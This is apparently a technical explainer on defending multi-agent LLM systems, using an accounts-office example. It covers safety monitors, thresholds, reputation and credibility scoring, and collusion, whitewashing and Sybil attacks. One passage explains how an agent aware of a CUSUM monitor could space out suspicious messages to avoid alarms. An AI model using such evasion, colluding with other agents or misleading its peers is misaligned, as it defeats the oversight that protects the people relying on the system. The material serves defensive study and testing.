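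But the classifier had learned to separate successful attacks from failed ones, and every session in its data contained an attack. Agents often look something up before they send an email. Across 13 models, the pattern appeared in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions, and in a small test it appeared in 88.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmless runs. If 1% of sessions contain an attack, at most 3.85% of the flags are correct. Checking the recipient did not solve the problem because it flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside companies. Leong withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the pattern as a first filter.

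The accounts office could make the same mistake. If every bad approval in its records came after a checker read the shared notebook, a monitor might learn to flag notebook reading, which checkers that are working properly also do all day.

### What different defences cost

A false alarm does much less harm if the agent can try again. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) measured this by running four defences on the same tasks, with and without attacks. The first added a warning to the agents' instructions. The second was a monitor, a separate model that judged each action in isolation. The third, a guardian, also judged each action but remembered earlier ones. The fourth, dual-LLM, used a separate model to summarise tool results so that the working agent never read the original text.

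The table shows results for groups of GPT-5.4 agents repairing software, with 50 runs in each condition. The first two columns of figures give the share of runs in which an attack succeeded, and the last gives the share of repairs completed when there was no attack.

| Defence | One compromised agent | Two colluding agents | Normal repairs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% | 55.5% |
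| Warning in instructions | 64% | 40% | 62.5% |
| Monitor | 12% | 30% | 52.0% |
| Guardian | 12% | 34% | 57.5% |
| Dual-LLM | 48% | 24% | 46.5% |

The monitor and the guardian worked well against a single compromised agent, but no defence had a measurable effect on collusion. Hagag and colleagues think the monitor failed because each colluding agent's actions looked harmless on their own. The warning had little effect here, but it cut successful attacks from 36% to 7% in a test with harmful requests to browser agents running on Qwen3-235B. An office therefore can't choose a defence based only on its result against one kind of fault.

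Only dual-LLM clearly reduced performance on normal tasks, by about 9 points, probably because its summaries left out useful details. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of normal tasks, but agents usually found another way to proceed, and the small drop in completed repairs could be due to chance. If every block had led to quarantine, that 28% of tasks would have lost an agent for no reason.

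Monitoring can also take time that agents need. In a separate test on assigning work to software developers, calls to the monitoring model were so slow that agents got only about 40% of their turns, and the researchers excluded those runs.

The monitor scored each action between 0 and 1, and Hagag and colleagues tried three thresholds for blocking.

| Monitor's threshold | Successful attacks by one compromised agent | False blocks in 50 normal tasks | Normal repairs completed |
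|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 | 52.0% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 | 58.0% |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 59.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 prevents 18 more attacks in every 100 attacked tasks and adds 48 false blocks in every 100 normal ones. If 1% of tasks are under attack, the lower threshold is worth using when a successful attack costs at least 264 times as much as a false block. If a false block leads to a retry costing 10 cents, the attack has to cost only about €26. If it leads to a €200 quarantine, the attack has to cost about €53,000. The same monitor may therefore need one threshold for blocking an action and a much higher one for quarantining the agent.

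These figures are rough because each condition had only 50 runs. The 95% interval for the rate of successful attacks is 6% to 24% at the lowest threshold and 19% to 44% at the highest. The attacks followed fixed templates, and Hagag and colleagues say this probably makes the defences look better than they would against an attacker who adapts.

### Testing a monitor before using it

The office should start with runs in which every checker works as intended. These should include the unusual but legitimate work that causes false positives, such as customs invoices, credit notes and a change in the freight rules. The office should use one set of runs to choose the threshold and a separate set to measure the false positive rate. It should also report how many working checkers it would have quarantined and how many payments it would have delayed.

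Repeating the same few cases is not enough to show that a failure rate is low. Leong found the expected pattern in all 289 successful attacks checked, but they came from only 87 different set-ups, and no single planned test had enough variety to show that exceptions were below 10%. By the same method, a test with no failures needs at least 35 distinct cases to support a failure rate below 10%, and about 380 to support one below 1%, so running one clean invoice 380 times would not be enough.

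Testers next run the system with seeded drift. They change a copy of a checker at a known point, for instance so that it skips the order search on 30% of invoices, and record whether the monitor detects the change and how much money the checker approves first. They should repeat this with a smaller change, a gradual one, and one that breaks no written rule. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) reports a test of that last kind, in which an agent slowly shifted from safe tools to riskier ones that it was still allowed to use. Rule enforcement was never triggered, but a monitor that compared the agent with its earlier behaviour raised an alarm about 126 steps into the 200-step shift. The test used a simple program in place of a language model, so the delay might be quite different with a real agent.

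Seeded drift resembles what the designers expected, so the office also needs to test the monitor on drift they did not expect. Someone who did not build the monitor should choose these cases and keep them secret until the threshold is final. The cases might include two checkers that make compatible mistakes, or a false notebook entry that has no effect for a week. Ready-made tests may not help with the second case, since Chu found no benchmark for threats that build up across sessions. The office should also repeat the test on each model it uses.

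Finally, testers should tell some agents how the monitor works and instruct them to get bad approvals past it. An agent that knows the CUSUM rule above could send one suspicious message, then ten clean ones to bring the total back to zero, and repeat this indefinitely without triggering an alarm. A second total, tuned to a flag rate of 5% with the same limit of 5, would catch that pattern at the fourth suspicious message. Testers should then tell the agents about the second total and measure how much money they can still get approved before an alarm.

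## Scoring each agent's reputation and weighting its influence

A reputation system adjusts each agent's influence slightly after every task. It works in a cycle:

1. Several agents answer the same question.
2. The system combines their answers, counting each one according to its agent's weight.
3. A database, a person, another model or the agents themselves judge the result.
4. The system updates each agent's reputation.
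5. The new reputations set the weights for the next task.

Suppose three checkers review each invoice, and each checker's weight equals its reputation, which is 0.90 for all three. As before, the lead agent pays if approvals carry at least two thirds of the total weight. On Monday, checkers 7 and 2 approve a €4,000 invoice that has no purchase order, and checker 3 holds it. Approvals carry 1.80 of the total weight of 2.70, or two thirds, so the lead agent pays. That evening, a program searches the order database and marks both approvals as bad. The reputations of checkers 7 and 2 fall to 0.82, while checker 3's stays at 0.90. On Tuesday, the three checkers give the same verdicts on a similar invoice. Approvals now carry 1.64 of 2.54, just under 65%, so the lead agent holds the invoice.

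Nobody has had to rule on either checker, but Monday's €4,000 is already lost. Weights based on past results can't stop an agent's first mistake or an invoice that all three checkers wrongly approve.

### The Beta reputation score

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple score for people trading online:

reputation = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

An agent's reputation score estimates the chance that its next result will be good. An agent with no record starts at 0.5. An agent with 98 good results and 2 bad ones scores 99/102, or 0.97. If its next ten results are all bad, it still scores 99/112, or 0.88. An agent that checks invoices could therefore approve ten bad ones in a row and keep nearly all its influence.

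The score falls so slowly because the Beta model assumes that each participant's chance of success never changes (ElSalamouny et al., 2009), an assumption that drift violates. To correct for this, Jøsang and Ismail multiply the old counts by a forgetting factor before adding each new result. With a factor of 0.9, a result from ten tasks ago counts about a third as much as the latest one.

| | After 98 good and 2 bad results | After ten more bad results | After another ten good results |
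|---|---|---|---|
| All results count equally | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.9 from the start | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

The second row assumes the first two bad results were spread evenly through the record. It starts lower because the discounted counts never total more than ten, so even a perfect checker can't score above 11/12, or 0.92. The reputations in the Monday example follow this rule.

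Forgetting also makes it easier for the agent to recover. Without it, the agent would need 330 good results in a row to get back to 0.97. But forgetting makes each mistaken mark more harmful. One bad result lowers the agent's reputation by about 0.08 with the forgetting factor and 0.01 without it.

Jøsang and Ismail also allow a result to be partly good and give more weight to results from valuable transactions. The office could weight results by value too, so that a checker can't make up for one bad €4,000 approval with a few correct ones worth €20 each.

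### Ratings that depend on the rater

If agents rate one another, a rating from a reliable agent should count for more. EigenTrust, a method that Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for peer-to-peer networks, applies this idea to the whole group at once. Each agent subtracts its bad experiences of every other agent from its good ones, treats negative totals as zero, and scales the results so that its trust adds up to 1. In the version that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, adapted for language-model agents, the system then repeats this calculation until the scores stop changing:

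new score of agent *j* = 0.85 × Σ (score of rater *i* × trust of *i* in *j*) + 0.15/*N*

Suppose checker 3 has a score of 0.20, checker 7 has 0.05, and each gives half its trust to checker 5. Checker 3's rating adds 0.10 to the sum and checker 7's adds 0.025. The last term gives each of the *N* agents a small share regardless of how the others rate it.

Zhang and colleagues compared Beta reputation, EigenTrust and five other existing methods in groups of ten agents, three of them compromised, on 100 tasks from each of three datasets. Under attack, Beta reputation had the highest average score of the seven on three of the four measures, and EigenTrust had the highest on the fourth, programming. With no attack, a plain vote with equal weights did best on three of the four, so weighting can slightly reduce accuracy when no agent is faulty.

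However, the experiment did not really test EigenTrust's main idea. The agents did not rate one another, so the researchers gave every rater the same record of results. When all raters agree, giving some raters more weight has no effect, and the formula reduces to each agent's share of the group's net good results plus a constant.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, did use ratings between agents. Each agent keeps its own discounted Beta score for every agent it deals with, and a model checks each message it receives for errors or misuse of tools. The agent can also ask others for their scores. It accepts a report if it already trusts the witness, or if the report is close enough to its own estimate:

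|reported score − own estimate| / √(variance of report + variance of own estimate) < limit

Even then, an agent gives a report less weight than its own experience. The system routes messages by these scores, steering work away from distrusted agents.

The test used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. When three of five agents had instructions to mislead the others, accuracy was 83.0% with reputation scores and 33.3% without them. With no attackers, accuracy was 88.2% with the scores and 86.9% without them. A single agent got 81.7%, so under attack the reputation scores mainly kept the group from doing much worse than one agent.

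### Credit for a group's answer

Reputation is easy to update once somebody knows which agents did well. Zhang and colleagues argue that older reputation systems transfer poorly to debates because nobody knows this. A buyer can see what a seller delivered, but after a debate only the group's answer is visible. The accounts office can avoid much of this problem because it logs each checker's verdict and can check it separately. It would be harder to assign credit if the checkers discussed a disputed contract and the lead agent wrote a single reply, because the reply wouldn't show whether a checker had the right answer but persuaded nobody, or had copied its mistake from checker 7.

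Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, try to estimate each agent's share of the result. After every question, a judge model grades the group's answer from −1 to 1, using a reference answer if there is one. The system then works out each agent's contribution, with all contributions adding up to 1, and updates its credibility score, which starts at 0.5:

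new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × grade)

The learning rate, η, controls how quickly scores change.

If the agents do not communicate, an agent's contribution is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is how much adding the agent's answer changes the grade of the group's answer, averaged over every possible order of adding the agents' answers one at a time.

In the example of Monday's invoice, the checkers have equal weights, and the grade is −1 for paying it, 1 for holding it and 0 before anyone has answered. Checker 7's approval changes the grade by −1 if it comes first, 0 if it comes second and −2 if it comes last, for an average of −1. Checker 2 also averages −1, and checker 3, which held the invoice, averages 1. Dividing each average by their total of −1 gives contributions that add up to 1, with 1 each for checkers 7 and 2 and −1 for checker 3. Because the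 grade was −1, the scores of checkers 7 and 2 fall and checker 3's rises.

Each additional agent doubles the number of combinations this method has to grade. If the agents talk to one another, the system would also have to rerun the discussion for every combination, so a judge model instead reads the discussion and assigns each agent a share between 0 and 1. The agents never see these shares, which makes it harder for them to manipulate the scoring.

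Because the judge's shares are never negative, the formula lowers the score of every agent that contributed to a wrong answer, including one that argued for the right answer. But the paper's examples do not follow the formula. In one, five agents got a question wrong. The two agents with shares of 0 gained 2%, the two with 0.40 lost 2%, and the one with 0.20 stayed the same. These changes fit a different rule, which subtracts an equal share (here 0.20) from each contribution and uses a learning rate of about 0.1.

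The system can combine answers by turning each one into a vector, averaging the vectors, weighted by each agent's credibility, and returning the answer closest to that average. Or it can give the answers and credibility scores to a coordinator model, which writes the final answer. The accounts office would be safer with a weighted vote, because a coordinator model might ignore the scores.

### Whether credibility scoring survives a faulty majority

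Most tests used five agents, three of which were told to give wrong but plausible answers. The agents ran on small models, and GPT-4o mini was the judge. The table shows accuracy when each question used six randomly chosen links between agents. Each cell gives the accuracy first for a coordinator that did not see the credibility scores, then for one that did.

| Agents' model | GSM8K (arithmetic) | MMLU (mathematics and statistics) | MATH (competition problems) | Open research questions |
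|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.5% → 47.5% | 20.5% → 35.5% | 33% → 40% | 1% → 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 6% → 12% | 12% → 21% | 6% → 11.5% | 72% → 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65% → 75.5% | 17.5% → 43% | 65% with scores | 42% → 59% |

The researchers also arranged the agents in a chain, with the most credible first, to limit a faulty agent's influence on the discussion. Accuracy in this arrangement improved by 5 to 20 points in all but one test, in which Mistral lost 7 points on the research questions. When agents did not communicate, using the scores raised the share of fully correct answers on the two mathematics tests and MMLU by about 2 to 6 points.

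With credibility scoring, accuracy on MMLU stayed within about 2 points of 31% as the number of attackers rose from one to four out of five agents, while simpler methods never exceeded 24%. Credibility scoring is therefore more accurate when attackers are the majority. Still, 31% is only 6 points above what guessing among four options would achieve, and it is too low for an office to rely on.

The method can work even when most agents are attackers, because the attackers do not control the feedback. A separate, stronger model grades the answers, often with access to the correct answer. When Ebrahimi and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B as the judge instead, the accuracy of the Qwen agents on GSM8K fell by 54%. GPT-4o mini was a poor judge of computer programs and often gave full marks to code that did not work. On a sample of 50 programming problems, the group with credibility scores solved at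 most 16%, compared with 32% for a single agent before any discussion.

Plain majority voting also beat credibility scoring on GSM8K, even though most of the agents were attackers. The researchers attribute this to errors in judging what each agent contributed to a long calculation. Majority voting probably did well because the attackers often switched to the right answer during the discussion, so more persistent attackers might do more damage.

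The scores also change far too slowly for an office that pays €4,000 invoices. At 2% per question, as in the paper's example, an agent would have to be blamed for about 34 wrong answers before it lost half its credibility.

### DRF: choosing agents by reputation

*DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for dynamic reputation filtering, uses reputation to choose which agents work on a task. The chosen agents propose solutions and rate one another's. An agent's score is the average of the ratings it receives, weighted by e^*r*, where *r* is the rater's reputation. Reputations run from 0 to 1, so the most trusted rater counts at most 2.7 times as much as the least trusted, and three distrusted raters can outweigh one trusted rater.

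If the score reaches a threshold set for the task, the agent's reputation, *r*, rises by 0.1 × score × (1 − *r*). If not, it falls by 0.1 × score × *r*. The second formula contradicts the paper's text, which says that worse work lowers an agent's reputation more. An agent with a reputation of 0.5 would lose 0.025 for a score of 0.5 and nothing for a score of 0. Replacing "score" with "(1 − score)" in the second formula would make it match the text.

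DRF also gives a bonus to agents it has rarely chosen:

bonus = √(2 × ln(total selections) / selections of this agent)

After 100 selections, an agent chosen 50 times gets a bonus of 0.43, and one chosen 5 times gets 1.36. If their costs are equal, the less-chosen agent ranks higher even when its reputation is near 0 and the other's is 0.85. The system therefore keeps testing agents that did badly early on. But it exempts any agent with a reputation above 0.9 from further reputation checks, which would be a serious mistake in a system where good agents can drift.

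In tests with 18 agents, DRF solved 92.9% of programming problems and 70.5% of logic puzzles, compared with 88.3% and 66.2% for DyLAN, the next-best method. All the agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, and Lou and colleagues simulated different abilities by telling some agents to give mostly wrong answers. The results suggest that peer ratings can separate consistently good agents from consistently bad ones. But each agent's ability stayed the same throughout, so the tests did not include an agent like checker 7, which worked well before it changed.

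### Where the feedback comes from

The most reliable feedback is ground truth, meaning a fact that the agents can't influence. For the rule about purchase orders, the order database provides it. But if the office can search the database before paying, it should block any payment that breaks the rule, as the written protocol does. Reputation is more useful for matters of judgement, such as whether to approve an invoice that is slightly above its order. The office may learn whether such a decision was right only weeks later, when a supplier complains or an auditor reads the file, and audits usually cover only a sample. If a person audits one invoice in twenty, a checker that always judges wrongly will have made about 200 bad decisions by the time the audits have found ten.

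A judge model can grade every answer immediately, but its mistakes carry over into the agents' reputations. Ebrahimi and colleagues also object that a judge good enough to grade the work should perhaps do the work itself. An expensive judge can still make sense if it grades only a sample, or if answers are much easier to check than to produce.

Agreement with peers is the easiest feedback to collect, since it needs neither a reference answer nor a judge, but it is also the most dangerous. In the earlier example, only checker 3 recognized that the note about the exempt supplier was false. If the office counted agreement with the majority as a good result, ten such invoices would cut checker 3's reputation from 0.90 to 0.37 and raise that of the nine misled checkers to 0.91, so the only checker that was right would have the least influence.

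*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) describes a better form of peer feedback, in which each agent must first solve the problem itself and then score another agent's answer from 0 to 1, ignoring how confident the other agent claims to be. If the system can't read the score, it records 0.5. This method would help checkers that have the facts to reach their own verdict, but it would help much less in a clone group.

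The office could use the database to check compliance with the firm rule, and audit randomly chosen invoices to assess judgement. It could also use disagreement among checkers to help select extra invoices for audit, but not to change anyone's reputation directly.

### What weighting costs

A new checker starts at 0.5, the same score as a checker with 100 good results and 100 bad ones. Suppose the newcomer and an experienced checker rightly approve an invoice, but another experienced checker wrongly holds it. If the experienced checkers each have a weight of 0.90, the approvals add up to 1.40 of the total weight of 2.30, or 61%, which is too little to approve the invoice, so the supplier has to wait. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, five good results would raise the newcomer's score to 0.84, so it can catch up quickly if the office judges its work.

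The problem is worse when low reputation means less work. An agent that gets no tasks produces no results, so it can't repair its score, even if a monitor marked it down by mistake. Credibility scoring can have a similar effect on an agent that is still working, because a low weight reduces its influence on the answer and therefore its contribution. If the system subtracts an equal share, as the paper's examples suggest, an agent credited with 5% of a correct answer in a group of five would lose 1.5% of its score even though the group succeeded.

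The office can avoid this trap if it keeps low-weight checkers reviewing invoices and judges each verdict by itself, whether or not the verdict affected the payment. This takes some computation, but it lets a blameless checker earn back its influence without putting money at risk. An agent on probation after quarantine can work the same way.

A single reputation score can also be unfair to a specialist. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) considers giving each agent a separate score for each skill. A checker that is excellent with customs invoices but poor with freight charges would then have a high weight only for customs. The paper warns that separate scores aren't automatically better. One reason for caution is that each score rests on less evidence. A checker with 100 results spread evenly over five kinds of invoice has only 20 for each, so a few wrongly marked results distort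 a score more.

Making scores easier to repair also helps a faulty agent, which can behave well until its weight recovers and then approve another bad invoice. Zhang and colleagues designed MiniRep to resist this attack, among others.

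## Protecting reputation scores from manipulation

Reputation weights can make a group's answer worse than a plain vote would if unreliable agents hold the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues give the example of ten agents working out the centre of a circle. Seven give the right answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with good reputations answer (3, 1). In a plain vote, the right answer wins seven to three. But if the malicious agents each have a weight of 0.95 and the others 0.40, the wrong answer wins 2.85 to 2.80.

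A stricter voting rule only partly helps. In the accounts office, approvals need two thirds of the total weight, so three checkers at 0.95 could force through a bad payment only if the other seven had fallen to about 0.20. But with the other seven at 0.40, the three could still block a sound payment, because the seven would have just under half the total weight.

Online markets and file-sharing networks faced similar problems long before language models. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) describes the main ways participants exploit a score and the usual defences.

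### Building trust and then betraying it

A participant can behave well until it has a high score and then exploit it. The usual defence is to make trust fall faster than it rises. Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, in *TrustGuard* (2005), calculate it in each period as

trust = α × *R* + β × *H* + γ × (*R* − *H*)

Here *R* is the participant's average rating in the current period and *H* is its average over earlier periods. The last term responds to sudden change, and γ is larger when ratings fall than when they rise. In one simulation, α was 0.2, β was 0.8, and γ was 0.2 for a fall and 0.05 for a rise. With these values, a checker whose ratings drop from 0.95 to 0.30 ends up with a trust score of 0.69, while one whose ratings rise from 0.30 to 0.95 reaches only 0.46. Without the last term, the scores would be 0.82 and 0.43, a change of 0.13 in each case.

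Srivatsa and colleagues also tried weighting each period in *H* by 1 divided by its rating, so that bad periods count more. This turns *H* into a harmonic mean. Nine periods rated 0.95 and one rated 0.10 then average 0.51, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary mean.

A short record of past behaviour is easy to exploit, because an attacker that knows its length can time its switches between good and bad behaviour to match. In a simulated network of 1,024 participants, attackers switched every ten periods. Their effort, measured as how far their good behaviour exceeded the trust it earned, was almost five times as great when the record covered 15 periods instead of 5. Summarising older periods more coarsely kept longer records small, so that eight numbers could cover about 256 periods.

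A score that reacts strongly to bad ratings lets the system punish traitors quickly, but it also makes honest participants easier to harm with false complaints, which Hoffman and colleagues call slandering. Making the score react less limits that harm but lets traitors keep their influence for longer. The accounts office can avoid much of this conflict by allowing only database searches and audits to lower a checker's score.

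### New names and false crowds

A participant with a bad reputation may abandon it and return under a new name, which Hoffman and colleagues call whitewashing. Systems that record only bad behaviour are especially vulnerable, because a newcomer looks as good as a participant with years of honest work. Beta reputation avoids that mistake, but a checker whose score has fallen to 0.37 would still gain by returning at 0.5. Starting newcomers at 0.2 would remove that incentive, but honest newcomers would have less influence until they had built a record.

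Whitewashing can also happen by accident. If the office replaces checker 7 with a copy of the same model, gives it the same instructions and calls it checker 11, the new checker may have the same fault but will start with an empty record. The office could attach each record to the model and instructions as well as to the agent's name.

A participant can also use many names at once. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that this is always possible without a central authority, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having similar resources. Giving several participants the same work limits the harm from one fault, but this protection is lost if one owner secretly controls most of those participants.

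Douceur's remedy is a trusted agency that certifies identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reviewed 90 papers that mention the problem and found that about half either recommended certification or offered no solution. An agency can charge for each identity to make large numbers expensive, but the whole system then depends on the agency. Tying an identity to an internet address fails if attackers can forge addresses. A more promising method maps which participants trust one another. False identities can vouch for each other freely, but few honest participants will vouch for them, so few links connect the two groups.

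A company that creates all its own agents controls their identities, so this attack poses little risk to it. But its groups of cloned agents can cause a similar problem without an attacker, because ten agents with different names may all run the same model.

### Mutual praise

When agents rate one another, dishonest ones can raise their scores by trading praise. They may do real work for each other, so the ratings come from genuine transactions. Hoffman and colleagues report that researchers observed this in Maze, a file-sharing system.

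EigenTrust gives more weight to ratings from agents with high scores. This offers limited protection because an agent may do good work and still lie about its competitors, as Srivatsa and colleagues point out. TrustGuard therefore has two separate defences.

The first defense is to require proof that a transaction took place. Before they start, both sides sign a description of the transaction and exchange signatures so that either both receive one or neither does. Only those who agreed to deal with a participant can then rate it. If the exchange goes wrong, a trusted third party settles the dispute, but an attacker can misbehave while that party is offline and keep its score until the party returns. Signatures also don't stop two colluding agents from signing as many transactions with each other as they like.

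TrustGuard handles such collusion by checking whether a rater's opinions match the observer's own. The observer compares ratings of participants that both have dealt with:

similarity = 1 − √(average of (own rating − rater's rating)²)

A checker can weight other checkers' ratings by how similar they are to its own. Suppose checker 3 rates three colleagues at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. An honest checker rates them at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, a similarity of 0.92. Checker 7, which is colluding with the third colleague, rates them at 0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, a similarity of 0.33. Checker 3 would therefore give checker 7's other ratings a little over a third of the weight it gives the honest checker's. In Srivatsa and colleagues' simulations, weighting raters by similarity worked better than weighting them by their trust scores when there were many malicious participants and when they colluded.

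The method assumes the observer's own opinions are sound. If nine checkers accept the false notebook entry about an exempt supplier, they will treat one another's ratings as credible and discount checker 3's.

A system could also look for groups whose members deal almost exclusively with each other. A program can check every possible group among ten agents almost instantly, but searching a large network takes so much computation that designers rely on approximate methods. More careful attackers avoid forming such a group. Hoffman and colleagues describe teams that take turns, with one team behaving well to rebuild its reputation while another misbehaves. The members may never deal with one another directly. A perfect defence against such attacks appears to be an open problem.

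### How MiniRep weighs the current answer

All these defences rely on past behaviour, so the first time an agent misbehaves, its answer still gets full weight. MiniRep, which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, also evaluates the agent's current answer before taking its history into account. It runs at the end of a debate, when the system combines the agents' answers.

MiniRep first gives each answer a quality score. Most of the score comes from a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) trained to estimate whether an answer is correct. The rest depends on how well the answer agrees with the others, and agents that run on the same model count as one source. A separate small network checks for signs of manipulation, such as unusual length, attempts to override instructions, or false claims of consensus.

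MiniRep flags up to three of the ten agents. A low estimate of correctness is not enough by itself to trigger a flag, because the answer must also show signs of manipulation or be unreadable. MiniRep then adjusts each agent's weight:

adjusted weight = historical weight × e^(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk) × penalty

Risk is at least 0.9 for a flagged answer. For any other answer, it is a quarter of the current evidence against the answer or half the agent's earlier record of suspicion, whichever is larger. The penalty is normally 1, but it falls to 0.01 for a flagged answer and to 0.02 for an agent still under suspicion from earlier tasks. If both apply, the two penalties are multiplied. An answer that MiniRep can't read gets almost no weight.

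In the circle example, suppose MiniRep does not flag the wrong answers but scores their quality 0.3 below the median and the evidence against them at 0.4. It scores the right answers at the median for quality and the evidence against them at 0.1. No agent has a record of suspicion.

| Answer | Historical weight | Multiplier | Adjusted weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), three agents | 0.95 | e^(−0.9 − 0.8) = 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
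| (3, −1), seven agents | 0.40 | e^(−0.2) = 0.82 | 0.33 | 2.29 |

The right answer now wins easily. If MiniRep had flagged the wrong answers, each would have kept a weight of about 0.000003. But the adjustment works only if the quality or risk scores distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If every answer received the same scores, the adjustment would shrink all the weights equally and the wrong answer would still win.

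### The cap on clone groups

Next, MiniRep limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. For a group of *m* agents, the limit is

largest member's weight × (1 + 0.15 × (√*m* − 1))

If the group's total exceeds this limit, MiniRep reduces each member's weight by the same proportion. Three equally weighted clones then count as 1.11 agents, and nine count as 1.30.

Whether this helps depends on which agents share a model. The table applies the cap to the original weights in the circle example, without the adjustment for quality and risk.

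| Models | Weight of wrong answer | Weight of right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong agents share a model; the rest all differ | 1.05 | 2.80 | Right |
| Seven right agents share a model; the rest all differ | 2.85 | 0.50 | Wrong |
| All ten share a model | 0.63 | 0.62 | Wrong |

The cap treats agreement among agents that share a model as weak evidence, which is reasonable, but it sometimes discards a correct majority. If an accounts office runs all ten of its checking agents on one model, the cap reduces every weight by the same proportion and can't change the result.

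MiniRep also requires information about which model each agent uses. A company knows this about its own agents, but an outside supplier could misreport it.

After applying the cap, MiniRep selects seven of the ten agents to decide the answer. It tries to include at least three clone groups and no more than three agents from any one group. It picks flagged and recently suspicious agents last. It then applies the quality adjustment and the cap again to the chosen seven and combines their answers by weight.

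### What MiniRep remembers

MiniRep updates its records only after the group's answer is final. It keeps separate records of each agent's long-term quality, recent quality and suspicious behaviour, and uses them to set the agent's historical weight for the next task.

Like TrustGuard, it lowers a score faster than it raises one. An answer worse than the agent's recent average moves that average 30% of the way towards the new score, while a better answer moves it only 8%. An agent averaging 0.80 that gives one answer scoring 0.20 drops to 0.62 and then needs nine answers at 0.80 to regain half of what it lost.

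A flag on a readable answer restricts the agent for the next three tasks. This restriction cuts the agent's historical weight by more than 99%, and the penalty for suspicion lowers it further. Other records of suspicion fade over time. Once the agent has given three unflagged answers in a row with quality no more than 0.05 below the median, each further such answer shrinks those records by an extra 10% to 25%. An unreadable answer doesn't count as evidence of malice, so a formatting fault won't damage a checker's reputation.

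### Mixed results

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep in the same experiment as Beta reputation and EigenTrust, with three malicious agents in every group of ten. The three sets of 100 tasks covered emotion labelling (GoEmotions), competition mathematics (MATH) and programming (HumanEval Pro). The researchers used seven attacks:

- All the attackers gave the same randomly chosen wrong answer.
- They searched for the wrong answer likely to do the most damage.
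- They supported one wrong conclusion with different answers.
- They behaved well for 30 tasks and then attacked on every task.
- They behaved well for 30 tasks, after which only some of them attacked at a time.
- An attacker changed one arithmetic operation in an honest answer.
- An attacker changed a boundary value or another fixed value in an honest answer.

The experiments combined these attacks with four mixtures of strong and weak models and four choices of which agents were malicious, giving 112 attack conditions per dataset. The table compares MiniRep with the best of seven older methods in each case.

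| Measure | Best older method, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best older method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion labels, exact match | 21.50% (Beta) | 21.75% | 19.59% (Beta) | 21.16% |
| Emotion labels, partial credit | 36.42% (plain vote) | 34.42% | 34.87% (Beta) | 33.94% |
| Mathematics | 59.25% (plain vote) | 66.75% | 54.37% (Beta) | 61.95% |
| Programming | 79.50% (plain vote) | 77.75% | 77.92% (EigenTrust) | 78.15% |

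MiniRep has a clear lead only in mathematics. Its lead there was about 7.5 points both with and without an attack, so much of it probably comes from picking better answers in general. MiniRep lost 4.8 points under attack, compared with 0.9 for Beta reputation. The lead also depended on how strong the agents were. MiniRep beat every older method in all 28 conditions with seven strong agents and three weak ones, but with only weak models it averaged 35.7%, just below Beta reputation's 36.0%.

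In programming tests with seven strong agents and three weak ones, MiniRep scored 81% or 82% when the attackers turned malicious together after 30 tasks, while the best older method scored between 78% and 81%. When only some of the attackers were active at a time, MiniRep won one condition, tied two and lost one. Some older methods also coped fairly well. When the attackers ran on the strongest models, Beta reputation fell from 79% to 75%, while TrueSkill, a rating system for online games, fell from 77% to 51%.

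MiniRep succeeded more by limiting the influence of attackers than by identifying them. In attacked mathematics tasks, at least one malicious answer reached the final seven 51% of the time with MiniRep and 31% with Beta reputation. But when one did, the group's final answer matched it 26% of the time with MiniRep and 41% with Beta reputation.

The detector was weak. On five of the seven attacks, it flagged 35% of malicious answers and 9% of other answers in mathematics. In programming, it flagged 9% of malicious answers and 5% of others on the same attacks. At the mathematics rates, if only 2% of answers were malicious, about 93% of its flags would be wrong. If false flags fell at random, a sound agent would also be restricted about a quarter of the time. These mistaken restrictions do little harm when ten agents answer the same question, but the office should not use these flags to quarantine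 checkers.

Every method in the experiment received the same stored answers, with no debate between agents, so the results do not show how MiniRep performs when attackers persuade others to change their minds. The 112 conditions reused the same 100 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues report no significance tests. The 0.23-point lead in programming could easily be chance. For emotion labels, MiniRep combined answers by a different rule from the older methods, so its reputation scores may not explain the difference in results.

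The limit of three flags matched the true number of attackers, which an office would not know. The researchers trained the detector on examples of five of the attacks, but mathematics accuracy was similar on the two left out of training, at 61.0% and 62.4%. They did not test attackers who knew how the small verification model worked and wrote answers to fool it.

### Open registries

An office that hires an outside agent has no record of its own on that agent. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for sharing such records on a public blockchain. Authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, according to a developer guide by Singh (2026). Its identity registry lists the agents, its reputation registry stores feedback from their clients, and its validation registry stores the results of checks by outside validators.

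Client feedback is the main weakness of reputation scores. Zhang and colleagues say that existing registries rarely tie feedback to verifiable interactions. Without that link, someone can praise an agent they never hired, and one owner can pose as many satisfied clients. Storing reviews on a public blockchain doesn't prevent this, since it can preserve false reviews too.

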